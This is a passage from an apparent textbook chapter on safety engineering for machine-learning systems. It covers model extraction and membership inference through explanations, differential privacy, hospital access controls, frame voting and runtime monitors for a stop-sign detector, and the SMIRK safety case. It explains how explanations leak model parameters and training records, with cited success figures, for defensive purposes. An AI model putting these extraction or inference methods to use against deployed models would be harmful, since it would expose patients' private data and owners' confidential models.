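4. Weigh the loss against the faults that readability could expose. Twenty more missed patients is a serious cost, although treatment could not have saved all of them. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, the asthma pattern alone caused 75 additional deaths. Nobody knows beforehand whether the data contain such a pattern, but it is more likely when past decisions, such as who received intensive care, affected the recorded outcomes. Planting known faults shows how many the reviewers would actually find.

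5. If the opaque model is clearly better, keep the best readable one as a check. Experts can use its curves to look for faults in the shared training data and examine the cases where the two models disagree most. Any surrogate should come with its fidelity overall and on the opaque model's known errors.

The choice between a readable model and an opaque one depends on the hazard as well as the size of the accuracy gap. A loss of 0.017 in AUC may be worth accepting for treatment decisions based on records of past care. A loss several times as large would be hard to justify unless reviewers had found serious faults in the opaque model that they could not repair. For the stop-sign detector, no readable model of the pixels is likely to meet SR1, so the team has to use an opaque network, keep the decision rules applied to its output readable, and base the safety argument on tests.

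## Explainability, robustness and the confidentiality of models and data

A hospital that uses a model to find tumours in chest scans has to keep the model confidential and protect the privacy of the patients whose scans trained it. Its doctors also need explanations of the model's outputs, and each explanation reveals some information about the model. The conflict is milder for the stop-sign detector, because its training images mostly show public roads and only engineers, assessors and investigators see its explanations.

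Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its responses, without access to its parameters. Testers judge the copy by its accuracy on new data or by how often it agrees with the original. A rival with a copy saves the cost of collecting and labelling data, and an attacker can search it for weaknesses without anyone noticing the failed attempts. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues add that people who know a model may game it, and that a model can contain sensitive information about its training data (*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, 2018).

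Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. Testers usually mix equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing is right 50% of the time. An attacker who is certain about 1% of the patients and guesses the rest is right only 50.5% of the time, which looks harmless. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) therefore recommends also reporting the share of members an attack finds at a low rate of false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, guessing finds 0.1% of the members.

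### Copying a model from its explanations

A linear model with d inputs calculates

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The input gradient of a linear model w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, which lists how much the output changes per unit of each input, is (w₁, w₂, …, w_d). One gradient explanation therefore reveals every weight, and the output that comes with it reveals b. Someone who sees only numerical outputs needs d + 1 of them to recover the model, because there are d + 1 unknowns and each output supplies one equation. The same holds for logistic regression after converting probabilities to log-odds. A logistic regression on the 46 features of the pneumonia data could be recovered from one explanation and its output, or from 47 outputs alone.

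Milli and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer of h units, under some conditions on the weights. The number of gradients needed grows roughly with h, while the number of plain outputs needed grows at least with d × h, which is a large difference for images with thousands of pixels.

The researchers also copied real networks, which they had trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained the copies on the originals' responses to other images of the same kind. A copy of a small convolutional network trained on the digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, or 1,000 that returned only outputs. On the photographs, the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and barely reduced it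 when the researchers copied VGG11 with a ResNet-18. Copying was no harder with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several slightly noisy versions of an image.

Counterfactual explanations can also help an attacker copy a model. They give a similar input that would have received a different output, such as the same loan application with a higher income. In one of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues review, a copy agreed with the original on about 93% of census records after 1,000 such queries. Later studies recovered decision trees and random forests exactly. But pixel-level explanations from LIME and SHAP (which uses game theory to divide an output among the inputs) gave too little information to help copy an image model. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is safe or unsafe in general, because the risk depends on whether the explanation preserves the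 information a particular attack needs.

A complete explanation of a readable model reveals the model itself, so explainability unavoidably conflicts with confidentiality. For example, all the curves of an additive model together make up the model. Its owner can restrict who sees the curves or rely on contracts, but cannot publish them in full and keep the model secret.

### Finding training records

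Training pushes a model's decision boundary, where its answer changes, away from the training examples. New examples tend to lie closer to the boundary, where a small change in the input changes the output more. Gradients there are larger and vary more between features, so a gradient-based explanation with unusually little variation suggests that the example was used in training.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this on six data sets. The table adds a minimum level of leakage that follows from overfitting alone. Suppose someone knows the correct labels and guesses that every correctly classified record was in the training data. With equal numbers of members and non-members,

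share of correct guesses = (training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy) / 2

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correct guesses from overfitting alone | Gradient explanations better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | 73% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | 84% | No |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | 70% | No |
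| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | 51.5% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | 50% | No |

Of the models trained on the two hospital data sets, only the badly overfitted one leaked membership information through its explanations. The photograph models also overfitted, but their gradients varied so much from image to image that they revealed little about whether an image was in the training data. Hiding the explanations would not have made those models private, because their accuracy alone reveals which images were used in training. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations gave an attacker any further information once the attacker knew the model's loss on each record.

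In the same study, attacks using explanations from LIME and SmoothGrad identified members of the training data no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues saw this as a possible defect in the explanations, because both methods query the model with unrealistic inputs and may miss what it has memorised. However, in a later study described by Oksuz and colleagues, a stronger attack using any of seven explanation methods, including these two, identified 2.2–3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Part of the improvement came from the attack itself, since a version without explanations also beat older attacks.

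Explanations that include training examples pose a much greater risk to confidentiality. Shokri and colleagues examined a method that explains an output by returning the training records that influenced it most. For data with many features, they could recover almost the whole training set, and minorities' records were at particularly high risk. A diagnostic tool that justifies its output with scans of similar past patients also reveals training data by design, as would a medical version of the network that compares parts of a bird with stored parts of training images. The hospital could store only examples from patients who have agreed to their use.

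An explanation can also expose the patient it describes, even if that patient was never in the training data. In a linear model, SHAP gives each feature a contribution of

weight × (patient's value − average value)

If age has a weight of 0.03 per year and the average age is 60, a contribution of 0.45 means the patient is 75. Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments that reconstructed private inputs from SHAP reports produced with commercial services, including those of Google and Microsoft. An explanation in an email or a log therefore needs the same protection as the medical record.

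### Protected explanations and their fidelity

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried to make 15 explanation methods leak less about training data. They adjusted each method's settings or, if it had none, capped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added noise. They tested an attack that identifies training images on a classifier of German traffic signs. At one false alarm per 1,000, the share of training images it identified fell from 28.8% to 0.3% with SHAP and from 21.5% to 0.1% with LIME. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, the share fell from 43.5% to 15.9%. Across all tests, they report 46.5–95% less leakage, with an average loss of explanation utility of at most 3.3%.

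Ben Hmida and colleagues measured utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so that small loss does not measure fidelity. A saliency map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. They considered a fidelity measure but dropped it because its values were inconsistent across methods. Before an assessor relies on protected explanations, the team should therefore repeat its planted-fault test with them and count how many faults reviewers still find.

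The leakage before protection is also uncertain. With a standard attack, seven of the methods revealed only 0.07–0.52% of the members on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The figures rose to 0.95–10.4% after the researchers prepared the attack with non-members from a different distribution. The attack may therefore have detected differences between data sources as well as membership.

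Protection against one attack may not work against another. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which small disturbances to explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than 0.7 percentage points. In another test, adding noise to a model's confidence scores did not protect its explanations, and a membership attack that used the explanations still had an AUC of 0.87–0.89. Adding privacy noise to counterfactual explanations worked better, bringing copying close to the level reached without counterfactuals, but it made the explanations less useful.

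### Robust models and their training data

Song, Shokri and Mittal reported in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that adversarially trained models are more vulnerable to membership inference. Duddu and colleagues used this interaction to illustrate their guideline. Adversarial training also fits the model to slightly altered versions of each training image, so each image influences more of the model's behaviour. If the model does not generalise equally well, its behaviour on training images differs more from its behaviour on new ones.

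In the CIFAR-10 tests of Yang and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was 16 points more accurate on its training images than on test images. By the formula above, this overfitting alone lets an attacker guess correctly 58% of the time whether an image was in the training set. For the ordinary network, the figure could not exceed 53% even with perfect training accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy is probably larger for disturbed images, because adversarial training aims for correct answers on disturbed versions of every training image, but the network achieved this for fewer than half of the test images.

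The conflict between robustness and privacy comes from poor generalisation, so it may shrink with more data or better training methods. Dropout might help, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether it reduced membership leakage. A team that needs both should measure this leakage before and after adversarial training.

How much the conflict matters depends on who could manipulate the inputs. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign, and few people would be harmed if an outsider learned that a picture of a junction was in the training set, provided the team had blurred faces and number plates. A hospital that receives scans only from its own scanners over a protected network faces less risk of manipulated inputs, but a privacy leak would do more harm, so it may reasonably decide against adversarial training.

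Reducing overfitting helps both accuracy and privacy. If the developers of the Texas model had cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 46 to 10 percentage points, an attack exploiting overfitting alone would have guessed correctly 55% of the time instead of 73%. Shokri and colleagues found that their attacks became more accurate the longer the models trained, so developers can reduce overfitting by stopping training earlier, as well as by using more data or dropout. None of these methods guarantees privacy, and a model with a small average gap can still have memorised a few patients.

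### Differential privacy and rare patients

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee. It compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget. A smaller budget gives stronger privacy because it sets a tighter limit on how much a single record can change the probability of any result. The allowance δ, often 0.00001, covers rare cases in which that limit fails.

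Developers usually enforce this by adding noise during training. At each step, the software calculates how each record would change the model's parameters and scales down any change larger than a limit C. It sums the changes, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model. The limit restricts each patient's influence, and the noise hides what is left. Every step uses part of the budget, so longer training requires more noise.

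The definition also limits membership inference. The share of members an attacker can identify is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ.

| Budget ε | Members identified at one false alarm per 1,000, at most | Correct guesses when half the records are members, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 8 | No limit | 99.97% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their method with noisy training at privacy budgets of 8 to 10. The models lost 10% of their utility on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on traffic signs. Budgets this large formally guarantee almost no privacy, but the noise can still help in practice. On traffic signs, leakage fell from 43.5% to 0.4% through integrated gradients, but only from 21.5% to 18.5% through LIME. A hospital should therefore ask for both the budget and the measured leakage, because a model described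 as "differentially private" may have only a very weak formal guarantee.

Rare patients bear more of the cost in accuracy. Models often have to memorise rare cases to get them right, and differential privacy limits memorisation directly:

P(right about a patient, trained with her) ≤ e^ε × P(right about her, trained without her) + δ

Suppose a model trained without a certain patient's scan recognises her rare tumour 5% of the time. With a privacy budget of 1, adding the scan to the training data can raise this to at most 13.6%. An ordinary model could memorise the scan and recognise it every time. Memorising one scan is of little use unless it helps the model recognise the same tumour in other patients, but a hospital may have only a few scans of a very rare disease.

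For a group of k patients, the factor in the limit grows to e^(kε), so the definition soon permits the model to learn about the group, although the noise can still prevent it. Suppose each training step uses 1,000 scans and adds noise equal to the maximum combined influence of five scans. A common finding present in 200 of the scans can be 40 times as strong as the noise, while a rare one present in two scans is weaker than the noise. Some of the noise averages out over many steps, but the common finding keeps its hundredfold advantage over the rare one. Giving rare scans more weight helps only until the influence of each scan reaches the limit C.

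Because this loss would barely change average accuracy, the hospital should compare recall for each disease and patient group at several privacy budgets. If recall drops in a small group, collecting more of its scans helps both accuracy and privacy, because the model can then learn from many patients instead of memorising a few.

Explanations computed only from a differentially private model keep its privacy guarantee for the training records. Some explanation methods also use a set of real patient records, which needs separate protection. The guarantee doesn't cover the new patient whose scan is being explained, or stop an outsider from copying the model. It also doesn't hide facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a particular infection. Waheed and colleagues know of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against that kind of leak.

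### Access, query limits and logs in a hospital

People who use explanations for different purposes need different amounts of detail. According to Oksuz and colleagues, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends access by role, together with query restrictions and monitoring. For the chest-scan model, access could look like this:

| Recipient | What the hospital provides | What it withholds |
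|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Marked regions on the patient's scan and a list of the model's known weaknesses | Raw gradients and other patients' scans |
| Patient | The main reasons in plain words | Numerical contributions, unless the patient asks for them |
| Public | The intended use, with missed tumours and false alarms for each patient group | Explanations of individual scans |
| Safety assessor | The model, its training records and full explanations, on a secured computer | Copies to take away |
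| Investigator | The scan, model version and explanation settings for one case | Unrelated cases |

Doctors lose little if the hospital withholds raw gradients, because few could use them. Deciding how much detail to show in the marked regions is harder. If the regions are too coarse, the doctor may not notice that the model responded to a label on the film instead of the lung. The hospital can test several levels of detail and choose the coarsest one at which doctors still reject as many wrong outputs as they do with finer detail. Restricting access by role gives only limited protection, because someone who sees only outputs can fit a second model to them and use it to compute explanations. An outsider who steals a doctor's account can also see everything the doctor can.

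Limits on the number of queries work poorly when each answer is informative. Milli and colleagues needed 100 gradient explanations to copy their small CIFAR-10 network, and a hospital that reads 200 scans a day would produce that many in half a day. The 10,000 queries needed with outputs alone would take 50 days. A real diagnostic network would be much harder to copy, but a limit that prevents copying from outputs may still allow copying from explanations. Oksuz and colleagues add that attackers can spread their queries over several identities, and that copying with few queries can look like normal use.

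A strict limit could also harm patients. After a major accident, the emergency department might use up its daily allowance by noon and leave the doctors without explanations. Software that alerts security staff to unusual use is safer than software that blocks it. Outside users with no urgent need, such as researchers testing the model over the internet, can have a fixed limit.

The hospital faces a similar choice with its incident logs. Storing an explanation with every output creates a second collection of sensitive data. The hospital can instead store only what an investigator needs to recompute the explanation, with a reference to the scan instead of the scan itself. This leaves fewer copies to steal, but the hospital has to keep old versions of the model working. It should also encrypt the log, restrict access and record who opens it.

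The retention period for logs should depend on how long harm takes to appear. If a missed tumour is typically discovered after two years, deleting the log after one year protects privacy but destroys the evidence. The hospital could move older entries to an archive that two people have to open together.

### When a supplier keeps the model secret

A hospital may buy a diagnostic model from a company that refuses to disclose the model's internals. The company may have good reasons, since an engineer with the parameters can copy the model exactly. But the hospital, or the firm that installs the model in the hospital's systems, still has to show that the whole system is safe.

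The hospital can test the model's outputs on its own scans, which provides valuable evidence. However, it cannot check the training labels, look for patterns like the one with asthma, or formally verify the network's response to a disturbance. It may not even know whether its test is fair. If some of its test patients were also in the supplier's training data, the score will be too high. For a model as overfitted as the Texas one, with 98% accuracy on training records and 52% on new ones, the hospital would measure 61% if 20% of the test patients were in the training data.

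The hospital can obtain much of the missing evidence without being given the model. An independent assessor can examine the model under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings. A third party trusted by both sides can compare the lists of training and test patients. The supplier can run tests designed by the hospital while an observer watches, and the contract can require the supplier to notify the hospital of every change to the model. For critical uses, the hospital should agree on these conditions before it buys, while it can still choose another supplier.

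If the supplier refuses them all, the safety case has to state which claims lack evidence. The hospital can then restrict the model to a role where those gaps matter less, such as a second check after a radiologist has read the scan and recorded a conclusion. The hospital should not treat the supplier's secrecy as evidence that the model is secure, because an attacker who obtains a copy can study weaknesses the hospital was never allowed to look for.

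## Requirements that collide when the model runs in a system

Model tests usually score one image at a time and set no time limit. On the road, the car has to decide from a stream of frames as it approaches a stop sign, and the detector shares a computer with other software. These conditions create conflicts that tests of the model alone do not reveal. The system around the model can also ease some conflicts that training cannot, such as the one between missing real stop signs and reporting false ones.

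### Voting over five frames

Suppose the detector only just meets SR1 and SR2, so it finds a stop sign in 95% of frames and reports a false one in 1%. The decision component brakes only if at least three of five successive frames contain the sign. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of confirming a real sign would be

10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.95⁵ = 99.9%

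The three terms cover exactly three, four and five detections. Replacing 0.95 with 0.01 and 0.05 with 0.99 gives the probability of confirming a false sign, about one in 100,000. The table compares this rule with others.

| Frames that must agree | Real signs confirmed | False signs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, no vote | 95% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.997% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
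| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 1 in 20 million |

Changing the confidence threshold can only trade missed signs for false ones, but requiring a detection in three of five frames reduces both. Even a one-in-100,000 chance of a false sign adds up, though, when the camera takes 30 frames a second. If the car checks the latest five frames after every new one, it will brake for a false sign about every hour and a half.

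The vote also takes time. At 30 frames a second, five frames take 0.17 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 3.3 metres. On a slippery road where the car can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 3), or 67 metres, to stop. That leaves 13 of the 80 metres in SR1, or 0.67 seconds, before the brakes must act. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) divides the delay before braking into perception and response. The vote takes up a quarter of the 0.67 seconds at 30 frames a second, and three quarters at 10 frames a second.

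### Errors that persist from frame to frame

At 20 metres a second, the car moves 67 centimetres between frames. If a branch hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next, and glare or a misleading advertising board is just as likely to affect both. Some published models don't account for this. *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, for example, assumes that frames are independent when it calculates how many a detector needs to find a person.

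Suppose the detector never finds 4% of the signs because hedges hide them, and finds the others in 99% of frames. Its average detection rate over all frames is still 95%, but the vote confirms only 96% of the signs instead of 99.9%. If half of the false detections come from boards that the detector mistakes for signs in every frame, the vote removes only the other half, leaving one false sign in 200.

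In simulated tests of SMIRK, the emergency braking system for pedestrians, the detector's misses were heavily clustered. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports results on video at 10 frames a second. Within 80 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 210 of about 152,000 images. Two or more misses occurred in 201 of the roughly 152,000 five-frame sequences, compared with about three expected if the misses had been independent.

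Long gaps in detection are more dangerous than scattered misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

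A safety case therefore needs an argument that connects errors in single frames to hazardous sequences. *The missing link* (2021) calls this connection a linking expression and lets it vary with the driving conditions. In one example, repeated position errors cause the car to misjudge the speed of an oncoming vehicle and turn left in front of it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside a share of the permitted risk for situations in which detection cannot work safely, and makes a cautious allowance for correlation in the rest. The risk from signs behind hedges belongs in that share, because more frames do not help detect them.

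To measure the real gain from voting, the team can:

1. record approaches to many different stop signs in each condition, and long drives past no stop signs;
2. play the recordings through the detector and the vote at normal speed, on the car's own computer;
3. count each sign once, as confirmed only if the vote succeeds while the car can still stop comfortably;
4. compare the result with the 99.9% that independence would give.

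If the vote misses 12 of 1,000 signs, that is ten times as many as expected if the errors were independent, and someone should review those 12 approaches for a common cause. The team can also try voting on every third frame. Errors in those frames are probably less alike, but the vote then takes half a second, in which the vehicle travels 10 metres.

The team should also measure the delay itself. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) takes the time at which the system recognises that a car has entered a state, such as being inside a road-work zone, and subtracts the time at which the car actually entered it. For the system's first warning, the median error was 1.3 seconds, and a few very large errors raised the mean to 2.7 seconds. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 26 metres in 1.3 seconds, far more than it travels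 during a five-frame vote. These figures combine early and late warnings, and the start of a work zone is harder to define than the presence of a sign. For stop signs, the team should report late confirmations separately, with the worst cases as well as the median.

### How a runtime monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs

Voting cannot remove a false sign that appears in every frame, but a runtime monitor sometimes can. The monitor checks inputs while the system is operating and rejects those that differ too much from the training data, because the model's output for such inputs is unreliable.

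One common type is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs it. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it usually reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor calculates

reconstruction error = average over all pixels of (original value − reconstructed value)²

and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. Some valid images are unusual and have large errors, while some invalid ones are simple and have small errors. Because the two groups overlap, lowering the threshold to catch more bad inputs also rejects more good ones.

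A monitor can easily reject more valid inputs than invalid ones. Suppose one input in 1,000 is invalid, and the monitor rejects 99% of invalid inputs and 2% of valid ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it rejects 99 invalid ones and 1,998 valid ones, so about 95% of its rejections are wrong. The car therefore needs a safe response to rejected inputs, as it does to inputs flagged as manipulated. If it ignored a rejected image of a stop sign, it could drive straight through a junction.

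### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar finds objects and calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a small YOLOv5 network, a widely used object detector, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then checks whether the part of the image showing the pedestrian resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can. The radar also reduces false braking, because a picture of a person beside the road is not on a collision course.

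Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in SMIRK. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe one, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it. SMIRK must therefore produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

The simulator produced all the images with exact labels. It showed eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, and five shapes, such as cones and cubes, in 20 scenarios each. Borg and colleagues kept the figures in separate data sets, using three figures for development and two for internal tests. Engineers who had not developed the model then verified it on the remaining three: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

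The monitor seemed to have almost no disadvantage in the internal tests, but the verification data gave a different result. In the internal tests, it reduced false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and increased missed pedestrians in that range only from 173 to 193.

| Verification images within 80 metres | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
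| False positives per 1,000 images (limit: 1) | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, and the monitor brought them within it. But the monitor also rejected nine correct detections for every false positive it removed, all within 50 metres of the car. The construction worker, the only man in the verification data, accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The detector had found him in 99.9% of his images, so the monitor probably rejected him because his work clothes differed from the clothes in the training data. The monitor cancelled part of the benefit of the detector's robustness to new clothes.

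Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but two results are less favourable than that suggests. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The measured rate was 2.3%, which passed only because the evaluation applied a limit of 3%. SMIRK also missed an average of 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, against a limit of 7%. However, each pedestrian figure appears in about 29,000 of those images, which puts the miss rate for the construction worker at roughly 9%. Borg and colleagues did examine the child separately, as the most difficult case for the detector.

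They also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for every pedestrian and never braked for a shape. It avoided a collision in all but two of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, and in those two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Only four of the 25 involved the construction worker. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real approaches, braking correctly in all 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

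Some of the monitor's limits are specific to its design. It could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at very close range, so SMIRK uses it only beyond 10 metres. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole image, it responded to large changes such as nightfall but missed the shapes, which were small compared with the background. They also made every rejection permanent, so after one wrong rejection SMIRK can never recognise that pedestrian. Permanent rejection is simple in a world with a single object, but a stop-sign monitor should let rejections expire so that voting can correct its mistakes.

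Borg and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses of their evidence. The simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, so the detector saw few of the things that might resemble a pedestrian on a real road. All the human figures share one radar signature, and all the shapes share a much simpler one. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks, and Borg and colleagues say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

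To correct the misses, the developers would have to return to data management, add people in work clothes, and retrain the monitor. They would then need a new human figure for verification, because the construction worker would no longer be unfamiliar.

### Smaller networks and faster answers

If the detector is too slow for the car's computer, developers can compress it by storing each parameter with fewer bits (quantisation), deleting parameters that contribute little (pruning), or training a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). Compression can also support confidentiality, since Duddu and colleagues found that larger networks leaked more about their training data.

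A smaller network may lose what it learned from rare examples, while its average score barely changes. Suppose 10,000 test signs include 200 damaged signs in heavy fog. The original network finds 9,800 signs, including 180 of the damaged ones. The compressed network finds 9,770, and all 30 extra misses are among these 200 damaged signs. Overall recall falls only from 98% to 97.7%, but recall for damaged signs in fog falls from 90% to 75%.

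Compression can also reduce robustness, because small rounding errors may change the answer for an image that the original network only just classified correctly. The team should therefore repeat the fog tests and the attacks on the compressed network. The attacks need new manipulated images made for the compressed network, since it may resist those made for the original but have weaknesses of its own.

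Before accepting these risks, the team should check whether it needs the extra speed. SMIRK's requirement of 10 frames a second allows 100 milliseconds per frame. Its network, with about 7.5 million parameters, took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 52. Further compression would have gained almost nothing, and Borg and colleagues note that a faster reaction would have had a negligible effect on the total braking distance. At 30 frames a second the limit would be 33 milliseconds, which the slowest frames would exceed. Borg and colleagues chose the small network because of its developer's published results on speed and accuracy. SMIRK is therefore evidence that a small network can be fast enough, but it does not show how much accuracy was lost by using one.

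The team can measure how much performance the network loses through compression by comparing the original and compressed versions on the same signs in each condition, as in the fog test. If the compressed network misses too many rare signs, the team has to return to model learning, for example to retrain it with more weight on those signs or to compress it less. A faster computer would avoid the conflict but would cost more.

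### Security fixes and fresh evidence

According to the team's matrix, a weakness stays open while the team revalidates the patch. How much new evidence a patch needs depends on what the patch changes.

Many fixes affect only the software around the model, such as the code that receives data over the network. The team can run the old and new versions on the same stored frames and compare their outputs. If all the outputs match and the slowest response is still fast enough, most of the old evidence still applies. The team needs this comparison because even a new version of a math library can change scores slightly. SMIRK reports a pedestrian only if the confidence score is at least 0.448, so a change from 0.449 to 0.447 turns a detection into a miss.

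A fix that changes the model's parameters, such as retraining to remove a backdoor, can alter the output for any image, so the new version needs full verification. Comparing average scores is not enough. Two versions may each miss 200 of 10,000 signs but share only 120 of those misses, so the new version misses 80 signs that the old one found. If most of those 80 are the same kind of sign, the update has created a new hazard.

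Good system design makes this conflict less frequent. If the developers keep the network-facing software separate from the detector, they can repair one without changing the other. They can also prepare temporary measures, such as switching off remote access, to protect the cars while verification continues. These measures need safety tests too, but the team can run those tests before anyone finds a weakness.

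In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices can settle part of the safety argument for an update in advance. A law of December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The current final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. An earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the three parts of a plan:

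- The description of modifications states exactly which changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, with pass criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, the supplier of a chest-scan model could plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one in every patient group. If it does, and the supplier has followed the rest of the protocol, the supplier can release it without another submission to the FDA. Releasing a version that misses more tumours in any group would deviate from the plan. According to the 2024 guidance, which is not itself binding but rests on binding law, a deviation generally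 makes the device adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure.

A plan saves the time needed for a new submission and review, but it does not shorten the tests. It is less useful for urgent security fixes, because a manufacturer cannot describe in detail how it will repair a weakness that nobody has found yet. Plans cover changes that would otherwise need a new submission, generally those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For lesser changes, the manufacturer only has to follow its quality system, keep records and, for some devices, file periodic reports. A patch that leaves all the model's outputs unchanged would probably count as a lesser change, which is another reason to keep the model separate from the surrounding software.

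### Measurements from cars on the road

Nobody labels the images that cars record in everyday use, so the team needs other ways to find errors. *Failing to Learn* (2017) tested two on video from a computer game. One used a tracker, which follows objects over time and can reveal a gap in a series of detections, and the other compared the two views of a stereo camera. For one detector, the tracker flagged 13,205 suspected errors and the stereo comparison flagged 8,572, with only about 2,600 in common. A car can benefit from using both, although people still have to check a sample of the suspected errors. Neither method is likely to find a stop sign that the detector misses in every frame and both views, but a map of known stop signs can reveal those misses.

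Each conflict needs a measurement of its own, and the result shows which earlier work the team has to reopen.

| Conflict | Measurement on the road | Work to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Few false stops ↔ early braking | False stops per 1,000 hours, and distance to each sign when the vote confirms it | The voting rule; data management if one kind of sign or board causes most errors; the safety requirements if no rule satisfies both |
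| Rejecting bad inputs ↔ accepting good ones | Share of rejected images that show a real sign, by condition and type of sign | Data management, then training of the monitor |
| Fast response ↔ performance on rare signs | Slowest frame times, and saved clips on which the original and compressed networks disagree | Model learning, then verification |
| Quick security fixes ↔ fresh evidence | Days from discovery of a weakness until the last car has the fix, and errors before and after the update | Verification; model learning if the new version makes new errors |

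Rare errors take a lot of driving to measure. To show with 95% confidence that false stops happen less than once in 1,000 hours, the cars have to drive about 3,000 hours without one. A hundred test cars that each drive an hour a day need a month. If the team releases a retrained detector every two weeks, each version gets less than half of those hours, and the team can justify combining hours from different versions only if it can show that the versions make the same errors. Frequent improvements to the model therefore make it harder to collect field evidence that any one version is safe.

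## Deciding between conflicting requirements and defending the decision

After training, a team may have several usable stop-sign detectors. One misses the fewest signs, another reports the fewest false ones, and a third works in the thickest fog. The car can run only one of them, and the team has to explain its choice in the safety case.

### The order of work

1. Confirm the conflict by measurement. The team compares the detectors on the same images and over the full range of confidence thresholds. Suppose one misses 2.8% of signs and reports a false sign in 0.8% of frames, while another has rates of 3.5% and 0.4%. If a higher threshold brings the first to 3.3% and 0.3%, it is better on both counts and the conflict has gone.
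2. Try to remove the conflict with better data or a different system design.
3. Fix the limits that may not be traded, whatever a detector gains elsewhere.
4. Discard every option that fails a limit. Then discard every dominated option, meaning one that another option matches on all requirements and beats on at least one. The options left are Pareto-optimal.
5. Choose among them by the harm their errors would do.
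6. Record the reasons for the choice and the findings that would reopen it.

A team that starts with step 5 may accept a loss that more images would have prevented. The first two steps need only development data, so the team can set its limits before it sees any results on the internal test data. If it sets them afterwards, it may be tempted to choose limits that let a favourite model pass.

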